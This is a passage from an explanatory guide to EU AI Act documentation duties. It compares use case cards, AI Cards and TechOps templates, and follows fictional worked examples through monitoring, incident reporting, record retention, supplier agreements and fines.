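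The group wrote on the use case card, under danger to life and health, that customers may be hurt. Two rows later, under malfunctions that matter to customers, it wrote "No risk", on the grounds that the factory uses the AI only for internal quality control. It also described the AI as an additional layer of security, although the system replaces the manual inspection of about 4,670 frames.

There is also a problem with the 99% target. Brajovic and colleagues give a formula for the size of a test set:

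n ≈ z² × p × (1 − p) / ε²

Here p is the expected error rate, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). To confirm a miss rate of 1% to within one percentage point, the factory would need:

2.58² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 659 defective frames

It has at most 500 defective frames, including those from a service partner, and needs many of them for training. The use case card lists both that number and the target, but nobody seems to have compared them.

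### Two cards about how people use a system

Use case cards are meant to help a provider work out which legal rules apply. Hupont and colleagues designed each card to cover one use because the same model can have very different uses. For example, an object detector could recognise pedestrians for a car or count people at a demonstration. The card combines a short form with a diagram of how people interact with the system, drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams.

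The group compared its card with seven earlier methods, including the original model card and FactSheets. None of the seven recorded the type of product or whether the system was a safety component, and a provider needs both facts to classify a system under Article 6. With a use case card, the designers of the penicillin sensor would have had to name an Annex I product or an Annex III area, and might have noticed that neither fitted. Providers should fill in the card before engineers start training a model. They would have to update the entry on safety components because the Digital Omnibus changed the definition.

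Commission policy experts helped design the card, and 11 people with a reasonable knowledge of the Act then reviewed it. This is a fair test of whether experts find the card sensible, but a small company without a lawyer might still find it hard to fill in.

AI Cards are for a wider audience, including users and the people a system makes decisions about. Their nine sections cover general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risk profile, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certification. Golpayegani and colleagues left out detailed documentation of models and datasets. The card instead links to a separate document for each component, so the water company could link its robustness card there.

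The group surveyed 23 master's students in data protection and law, some of whom held senior jobs. They gave the framework a usability score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average. Some students suggested adding the system's limitations and information about tests. An ordinary model card already includes both, which is a good reason to use one alongside the framework.

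### How TechOps works

The linked TechOps documents are plain text files that developers can store alongside their code. Lucaj and colleagues recommend never changing a released version, so that someone can later see what the team knew on a particular date.

TechOps' *Model Documentation Template* covers the model's architecture, training, data splits, metrics and the reasons for choosing them, comparison with a simple baseline, and bias tests. It covers more topics than the IARC but has much less detail on robustness, with a single line about testing edge cases or adversarial examples. The water company could link to its robustness card there.

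TechOps' *Application Documentation Template* goes furthest beyond a model card. Its fields include prohibited uses, data-flow diagrams, response times, fallback systems, access control, staff training and ways to override the AI. An engineer who filled in the data flow and response times for the water system would have a good chance of finding the 15-minute radio delay.

The templates still have no field for signed test reports, for changes planned in advance or for deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable. The application template includes monitoring procedures, but none of its fields refers to point 9 of Annex IV, which covers post-market monitoring.

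The TechOps home page describes the templates as the first its designers know of to "completely map" their sections to the Act. Several of the references don't match the European Commission's text of Annex IV:

| Field | Reference in TechOps | Subject of that item | Better reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of data | Point 5 | Risk management | 2(h) |
| Known applications of a model | 1(f) | Photographs and illustrations of products | 1(a) |
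| Bias analysis | 2(f), among others | Planned changes | 2(g) and 3 |

The first of these errors is in TechOps' *Data Documentation Template*, and the other two are in the model template. They are easy to correct, but a provider that used the references as its checklist could mark risk management as complete after describing its encryption.

### What the three TechOps trials show

Lucaj and colleagues tried each template on a different example. The data example covers skin tones in an online clothing shop's photographs and includes a warning to developers that most of the customers had light skin.

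The model example documents ALiSNet, a neural network from the same project. Customers photograph themselves from the front and side, and the network finds their silhouette so that the shop can recommend a size. It worked well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its performance differed measurably between body shapes. Even for the body shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than a trained person's typical error with a tape measure. Lucaj and colleagues still advise testing the whole application, because small errors can grow as they pass through its other parts.

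These two documents are useful because they report real weaknesses. However, recommending clothes sizes isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the documents don't show how the templates work under the pressure of launching a high-risk product.

The third example is about a high-risk system that uses cameras and sensors to protect construction workers. It gives an alert if, for instance, someone isn't wearing a helmet or enters a dangerous area. TechOps' *SafeSiteAI Application Documentation* describes the system as fictional, although the abstract of the TechOps paper describes it as "deployed". The documentation lists Vandelay Industries as the system's provider and George Costanza as its main developer, both names from the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

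An invented example can still show what a completed template looks like, and this one is rather thin:

| Subject | Entry in the example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | See the model registry | No figures |
| Risks | Undetected hazards and privacy violations | No likelihood or severity, although the template has a field for both |
| Classification | High-risk under Article 6(1) | No Annex I product named |
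| Declaration of conformity | System, provider and laws | No date or signature |

The classification also looks doubtful. A system that checks whether workers wear helmets may fit better under Annex III's employment category, which covers monitoring workers' behaviour, than under the product route of Article 6(1).

The construction system uses ALiSNet to find people in its video, but the shop's developers built that network for customers standing still in front of a phone. A reader who follows the link between the documents can see the mismatch within minutes and ask whether anyone has tested the network on workers bending down behind machinery. The network's origin would be much easier to miss in one long document for the whole system.

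None of the three trials was a conformity assessment. Lucaj and colleagues write that the data and model documents can help a high-risk provider comply with Annex IV only "in part". Their 15 interviewees were mostly researchers and developers, and included two legal researchers but no auditor or regulator. The trials therefore show that technical staff can use the templates, but not whether a notified body would accept the completed documents.

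### The official short form

Under amended Article 11(1), SMEs, including start-ups, and small mid-caps may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way, using a form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. No research template has this legal status, so a notified body could ask a company that uses TechOps to arrange the same information differently.

A small company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the official form and can't leave out the parts of Annex IV it finds difficult. It should confirm that the Commission has published the form before planning to use it. If the form isn't available, the company has to work through the full Annex IV list, and TechOps would be a reasonable place to start.

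More firms can use the short form than can use the simplified quality management system under Article 63. For example, if a sensor manufacturer bought 30% of the water company, the company could still use the short form as long as it stayed within the size limits.

A notified body must accept the form, but it doesn't have to accept what a company writes on it. If the water company reported only 52% coverage at a sensor offset of 3%, the assessor could conclude that the system wasn't robust enough.

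### How completely people fill in cards

Developers don't always complete every section of a template. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis of about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that they filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The last two are among the subjects that matter most for Annex IV.

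Those cards were voluntary, and many came from people with no product to sell, so a provider with a legal duty and an assessor to satisfy should do better. But the examples above also have gaps, even though they came from experts who wanted to show their templates at their best. The bicycle example leaves out the template's rows on past incidents, cybersecurity and the system's risk class under the Act.

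Lucaj and colleagues' TechOps interviews suggest some reasons. Practitioners without a legal background often didn't know what the Act required them to document. Seven of the 15 interviewees worried that the templates were too long for someone with one specific task. Two didn't see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. The researchers had to explain that in a field such as finance, these settings can help an inspector judge how biased a model might be.

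The group concluded that, in practice, developers would mainly record information that software generated while they were coding. Software can easily collect version numbers, settings and test scores. It can't collect the water company's reason for choosing a limit of 0.08 bar or what operators do after a false alarm, so automation helps least with the fields that need the most thought.

### Do templates replace safety work with form-filling?

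Filling in a template takes time that engineers could spend testing. A completed form can also make managers think that someone has dealt with the risks. The bicycle example gives this objection some support. Seven of its 17 risk entries begin with "No risk", including the one on malfunctions that matter to customers, and filling in that entry did not make the frames safer.

Lucaj and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that completing their templates involves real reflection on how a system works and what the law requires, which makes "ethics washing" less likely. Their interviews offer some evidence for this, because a few participants said the templates helped legal and technical staff understand each other. They don't show that the systems became safer. Researchers could test that by giving a template to some teams but not others, then counting the faults each group found before release.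 The trials of these four templates mainly tested whether people found them clear, useful and complete.

A better argument for templates is that they make omissions easy to find. If the water company's risk table has a severity column, an empty cell is obvious, but a reader might not notice that a ten-page report never mentions severity. Software can do some of this checking. Golpayegani and colleagues give the example of a query that checks whether a provider has recorded any measures against discrimination. A similar query could have found the missing likelihoods and severities in the construction example.

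Contradictions are harder to detect automatically. In the bicycle example, probably only a person who had also read the row about injured customers would object to "No risk". The template at least puts the two entries close together. A company could help the reviewer by requiring a reason and a test report number for every "No risk". The bicycle factory would then have needed a report showing that no defective frame could reach a customer, which its own 99% target rules out.

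## How should a card fit into the provider's quality and risk management?

Windmann and colleagues write that a provider of a high-risk system has to embed their card in a broader quality and risk management framework, but they leave the design of that framework to the provider. The water company could do it with a written procedure of six steps. (The company, its dates and its reference numbers are fictional, as before.)

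1. The quality manager decides when engineers must make a card, and who makes it. In this company, a named engineer makes one before every release, after any change to the system, after a monitoring alarm, and at least once a quarter.
2. Before each test, the engineer copies the limits from the risk management file into the test settings, and the software records the date.
3. The software runs the tests and generates the card, even if the model fails.
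4. A second engineer reviews the card, then signs it or rejects it with reasons.
5. The software adds identifiers that connect the card to the company's other records.
6. A change to the system or a monitoring alarm sends the engineers back to the second step.

The second step links the limits to the risk they are meant to control. Suppose the company has decided in its risk file that the system may miss at most 10 of every 1,000 dangerous events, at any sensor offset likely to occur in practice. In simulations, the model meets this requirement as long as its 90% intervals contain at least 85% of outcomes, and misses rise steeply below 85%. The company can then explain why it chose 85%, and an inspector can see that it did so before the test.

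Automation suits the third step, but reviewers may start signing cards without reading them, because most of the contents never change. The software could highlight whatever differs from the previous card. The reviewer should also check a few things that software can't judge, such as whether the stress tests still match the network and the intended use still matches the sales brochure.

The identifiers might look like this:

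| Subject | Identifier on the card | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Model | WP-1.0 and a hash | The exact model file that customers run |
| Data | D-31 | Raw readings, processing steps and data split |
| Code | C-208 | Training and test code |
| Tests | T-112 | Full test logs and the signed report |
| Risk | R-07 | The risk file's entry on sensor offsets |
| System | S-1.0 | Technical documentation for the whole system |

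A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so a matching hash lets the company prove that it tested the same model it sold. The links should work in both directions, so that an engineer who changes risk entry R-07 can find every card that relies on it.

### From a failed test to a release

In January 2028, the engineer tests model WP-1.0. It passes at a sensor offset of 1%, but at 2% only 71% of outcomes fall inside its intervals, and it misses 40 dangerous events per 1,000. The risk file lists a 2% offset as likely in practice, so the second engineer rejects the card. The company keeps the rejected card with the test logs.

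The company decides to add the two-sensor cross-check, and engineers set it to trigger when the two readings differ by more than 1%, the largest offset at which the model passed. With the cross-check, the system misses about 7 events per 1,000 while an offset is present, which is within the limit of 10.

The model itself hasn't changed, so it fails the 2% test again, and the new card must still show the failure. Deleting that row would be a mistake, even though the rest of the system now deals with the problem. The row would be an important warning if somebody later removed the second sensor.

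Three other parts of the card change. The operating range now requires the two sensors to agree within 1%. A new reference points to the separate test of the cross-check, and the limitations field now includes a warning that the cross-check fails if both sensors drift in the same direction. The company also has to update documents outside the card, including the system architecture and the instructions for use, because operators need to know what to do when the screen shows that the forecasts have stopped.

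The second engineer signs the new card. The head of operations, who has the authority to accept the remaining risk, signs the risk file. The company then completes its conformity assessment, signs the declaration of conformity and makes its first sale on 1 March.

### What the monitoring plan has to cover

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. In Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the amended Act, the provider must use this data to evaluate whether the system still meets all the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must base this monitoring on a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

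The card helps with the first two questions in the water company's plan.

| Question | Source | How often | Place on the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the pressure readings changed? | Sensor data | Daily | Yes |
| Are the forecasts still accurate? | Forecasts compared with later readings | Weekly | Yes |
| Did the system miss dangerous events? | The utility's records of bursts and contamination | Monthly | Only as an added metric |
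| Do warnings arrive in time? | System logs | Monthly | No |
| Do operators act on the warnings? | Visits to the control room | Twice a year | No |
| Do other AI systems interfere? | The utility's list of connected software | Twice a year | No |
| Are there new security weaknesses? | Notices from suppliers | Weekly | No |

Drift monitoring, which compares new data with the training data, is useful but easy to overrate. Readings can change harmlessly, for instance when a cool summer reduces demand. The model can also get worse while the readings look the same. For example, if the utility installed faster valves, the pressure might stay in its usual range but fall much more quickly after a valve opened. The distribution of readings would barely change, even though the training data contained no such fast drops.

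The question about other AI systems comes from Article 72(2), which requires the provider to analyse the system's interactions with them where relevant. For example, the utility might buy software that schedules its pumps for when electricity is cheapest. Both systems might work well alone, but the scheduler could start several pumps together and produce pressure patterns that the model can't forecast.

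Much of the data belongs to the utility, and the Act doesn't specify how often or in what format deployers must report to the provider. The company should set these terms in its sales contract, or it could have no data for its monitoring plan.

Monitoring is harder for the firm that sells CV-sorting software. The water company can compare each forecast with the actual pressure half an hour later, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The firm could ask customers to have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications every quarter. Checking for drift in the applications would not replace this review, because the software could keep rejecting the wrong people even if the applications stayed much the same.

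The original Act required the Commission to adopt a detailed template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. Because that date is only three months before the duties start for the uses listed in Annex III, the water company should draft its plan earlier and compare it with the template later. Medical device makers and other providers that already have a monitoring plan under Section A product laws may add the AI Act's elements to that plan if it gives equivalent protection.

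### A drift alarm

In September 2028, the monitoring software raises an alarm in one of the ten cities that use the system. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the city's recent readings and the training data has reached 0.25, above the company's alarm threshold of 0.15. The software compares each month with the same month in the training data, so that normal seasonal changes don't trigger the alarm.

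The engineer calls the utility and learns that it has lowered the pressure at night to reduce leaks. The engineer then checks the live results to see whether this has made the forecasts worse. Only 81% of outcomes now fall inside the 90% intervals, below the minimum of 85%.

The company can't wait for the next spring retraining, because Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to tell the deployers concerned. The company switches the city to the fixed alarm that afternoon and informs the utility. It also considers whether the system presents a risk to health or safety. If so, the company must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

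Engineers then retrain the model on readings that include the lower night pressure. The new model, WP-1.1, has a mean error of 0.05 bar and interval coverage of 89% on recent data from the city. It goes through the whole procedure and gets its own card. The other nine cities still use WP-1.0, so the company has two current cards and must record which city uses which model.

### Is the fix a substantial modification?

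The cross-check wasn't a substantial modification, because the term covers only changes made after a system has gone on the market or into service. WP-1.1 comes after the first sale, so it could count as one, depending on whether the company planned the change in its initial conformity assessment and, if not, how the change affects compliance or the intended purpose.

| Change after the first sale | Planned? | Effect | Substantial? |
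|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after an alarm, as described in the original assessment | Yes | Results within the limits | No |
| The same retraining, when the assessment mentions only spring retraining | No | Results within the limits | Probably not |
| Removing the cross-check to save money | No | Less resistance to sensor faults | Yes |
| Letting the forecasts control the pumps | No | New intended purpose | Yes |

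The second case is uncertain because the definition depends on whether compliance "is affected", and the Act doesn't specify whether an improvement counts. The Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle this. Until then, a provider can avoid the problem by planning changes in advance.

The water company should therefore describe in item 2(f) of the technical documentation more than the spring retraining. The entry could allow retraining whenever live coverage falls below 85%, if engineers change only the data, repeat every test and get a second engineer's signature. "We will improve the model from time to time" would be too vague, since the item requires a detailed description and the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

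Article 43(4) expressly provides that planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale are not substantial modifications. Even if that rule doesn't cover the water model, the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

If a change is substantial, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, even if it supplies the new version only to existing customers.

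### When the system contributes to an accident

The drift alarm didn't lead to a serious incident, because nobody was hurt. Suppose a main bursts that December, the system gives no warning, and contaminated water puts several residents in hospital. The utility must immediately inform the company, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The company must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened.

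| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits. In the hospital case, the company must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

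The reporting deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Act doesn't explain when the deployer's knowledge counts. On a strict reading, a utility that waited ten days before telling the provider could leave it only five days to report. The sales contract should therefore include a 24-hour phone number for reporting incidents to the provider.

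Engineers who fix the model at once could destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The company can switch to the fixed alarm, save an untouched copy of the model and the readings, report the incident, and only then start experimenting.

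The card would help investigators identify the model and check whether the readings were inside its operating range. It might also embarrass the company. If both sensors had drifted together, the card would prove that the company knew about this weakness before the accident. That gives companies a reason to write vague cards, which would be bad for everyone else. The company's best protection is a risk file that shows what engineers did about the weakness and why someone judged the remaining risk acceptable.

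Some providers already report incidents under equivalent EU rules. For their Annex III systems, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

### Keeping the records for ten years

The ten-year rule in Article 18 covers the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body, as well as the technical and quality management documentation. The water company made its first sale on 1 March 2028, so it must keep all these records until at least 1 March 2038. Since it will sell newer versions in the meantime, it would be safer to count from the last sale of each version.

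The rejected card from January belongs in the archive too, because Annex IV requires all test reports.

The system's automatic logs have a shorter minimum retention period, normally six months. If the company deleted the September logs the following spring, the card for WP-1.1 would refer for years to an alarm that nobody could check. The company should save the relevant part of the logs with the card. It should also save the plots as ordinary images and the results as plain numbers, because an interactive card from 2028 may not open in 2038.

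### When the model comes from a supplier

If the water company had bought its model from a specialist forecasting firm, it would have to rely on a card that someone else wrote and on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplied items in Article 25(4).

A card for each version would be a good start, but the agreement should cover several other things:

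- the signed test reports and logs behind the card, including failed tests
- notice before the supplier changes the model
- a way for the provider to run its own tests
- help within hours if there is a serious incident
- copies of the records in case the supplier goes out of business

The provider's own tests matter most, because the supplier may have tested the model on another city's sensors, and its card can't show how the model performs with this company's radio delays or cross-check. The agreement should also cover confidentiality, because Article 25's paragraph on trade secrets mentions the second and third paragraphs but not the fourth. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

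If the water company instead bought a finished AI system that isn't high-risk, such as a forecasting tool for factories, and gave it a high-risk purpose, the seller would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The card's intended use field could easily contain that exclusion, so the buyer should read that field before signing anything.

### Building on a general-purpose model

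The CV-sorting firm might build its product on a large language model from another company. Developers of general-purpose models must give such customers the information listed in Annex XII of the Act. The list is useful but includes little evidence about performance.

| What the CV-sorting firm needs | In Annex XII? |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes |
| Formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes |
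| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Yes |
| Error rates for applicants with a long-term illness | No |
| Effect of small changes in the wording of a CV | No |
| Notice before the model changes | No |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that brings together the information the Act requires about general-purpose models. The form marks which entries are for companies building on the model and which are for authorities. It makes the information easier to find, but it doesn't contain tests of the model in a particular product, and a model developer can't know how well its model will, for example, sort CVs for a specific hospital.

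The firm therefore has to test its complete product and write its own card. It should also fix the exact version of the language model in its contract, if the developer offers this. Otherwise the developer could update the model at any time, and the firm's card would describe an earlier version of the product.

The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, so someone who downloads an open language model may need an agreement but have nobody to sign it with. The Act has no obvious solution to this problem.

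### Who examines the file

For most uses in Annex III, including water supply and recruitment, only the provider examines the system before the first sale. Annex VI requires the provider to check that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows the system meets its requirements. The provider must also verify that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. The water company could do part of this by choosing a few cards at random and following every identifier to its source. This could reveal problems that the card alone wouldn't, such as T-112 leading to an empty folder.

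Other cases require a notified body. Providers of the biometric systems in Annex III can avoid using one only if they apply harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, plus parts of Annex VII.

| Examiner | When | What it can ask for beyond the card |
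|---|---|---|
| Provider (Annex VI) | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Any of its own records, staff and systems |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Before certification and in periodic audits | The full quality and technical documentation, the datasets, more tests, access to the premises and, as a last resort, the trained model and its parameters |
| Market surveillance authority | Any time after sale | The documentation, the datasets, automatic logs and, under strict conditions, the source code |

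Under Annex VII, the notified body can refuse a certificate. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, although the notified body can extend them after a reassessment. The provider must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The provider therefore can't release a retrained model just because a second engineer has signed its model card.

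A market surveillance authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests based on the data and documentation have not been enough to do so. Good records could therefore help a company keep its code private. If an authority can't get information it needs about a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

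The AI Office supervises many systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with an exception for critical infrastructure. An AI laboratory that sold recruitment software based on its own model would report serious incidents to the AI Office, while the water company would report to a national authority.

For the water company, the first outside examination might come several years after the release, perhaps only after an accident. The engineer who ran the tests may have left by then, so whoever answers the authority's questions will depend on the signatures and identifiers from 2028.

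### Fines

A provider that breaches its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. In both cases, the maximum is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for SMEs and small mid-caps.

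| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum for a breach of duties | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €8 million | €240,000 | €80,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large company | €300 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

A card could lead to the second kind of fine even if every figure on it were correct. If an authority asked the water company for all its test reports and the company sent only the signed card, the answer would be incomplete, because it would leave out the rejected card and its test report.

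The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the €15 million category of fines, so a missing supplier agreement can now lead to a large fine. The new entry covers "providers and operators". A firm that supplies only a forecasting model may be neither under the Act's definitions, so the water company could be the only one at risk of this fine.

Articles 72 and 73 aren't on the list of breaches in that category. But the duty to have a quality management system is on it, and that system must include procedures for monitoring and incident reporting, so a provider that neglected either could still face the larger fine.

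Authorities must consider the circumstances of each case, including whether the company was negligent, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, how well it cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. The water company's response to the September alarm would count in its favour on several of these points, provided it could still produce the records.
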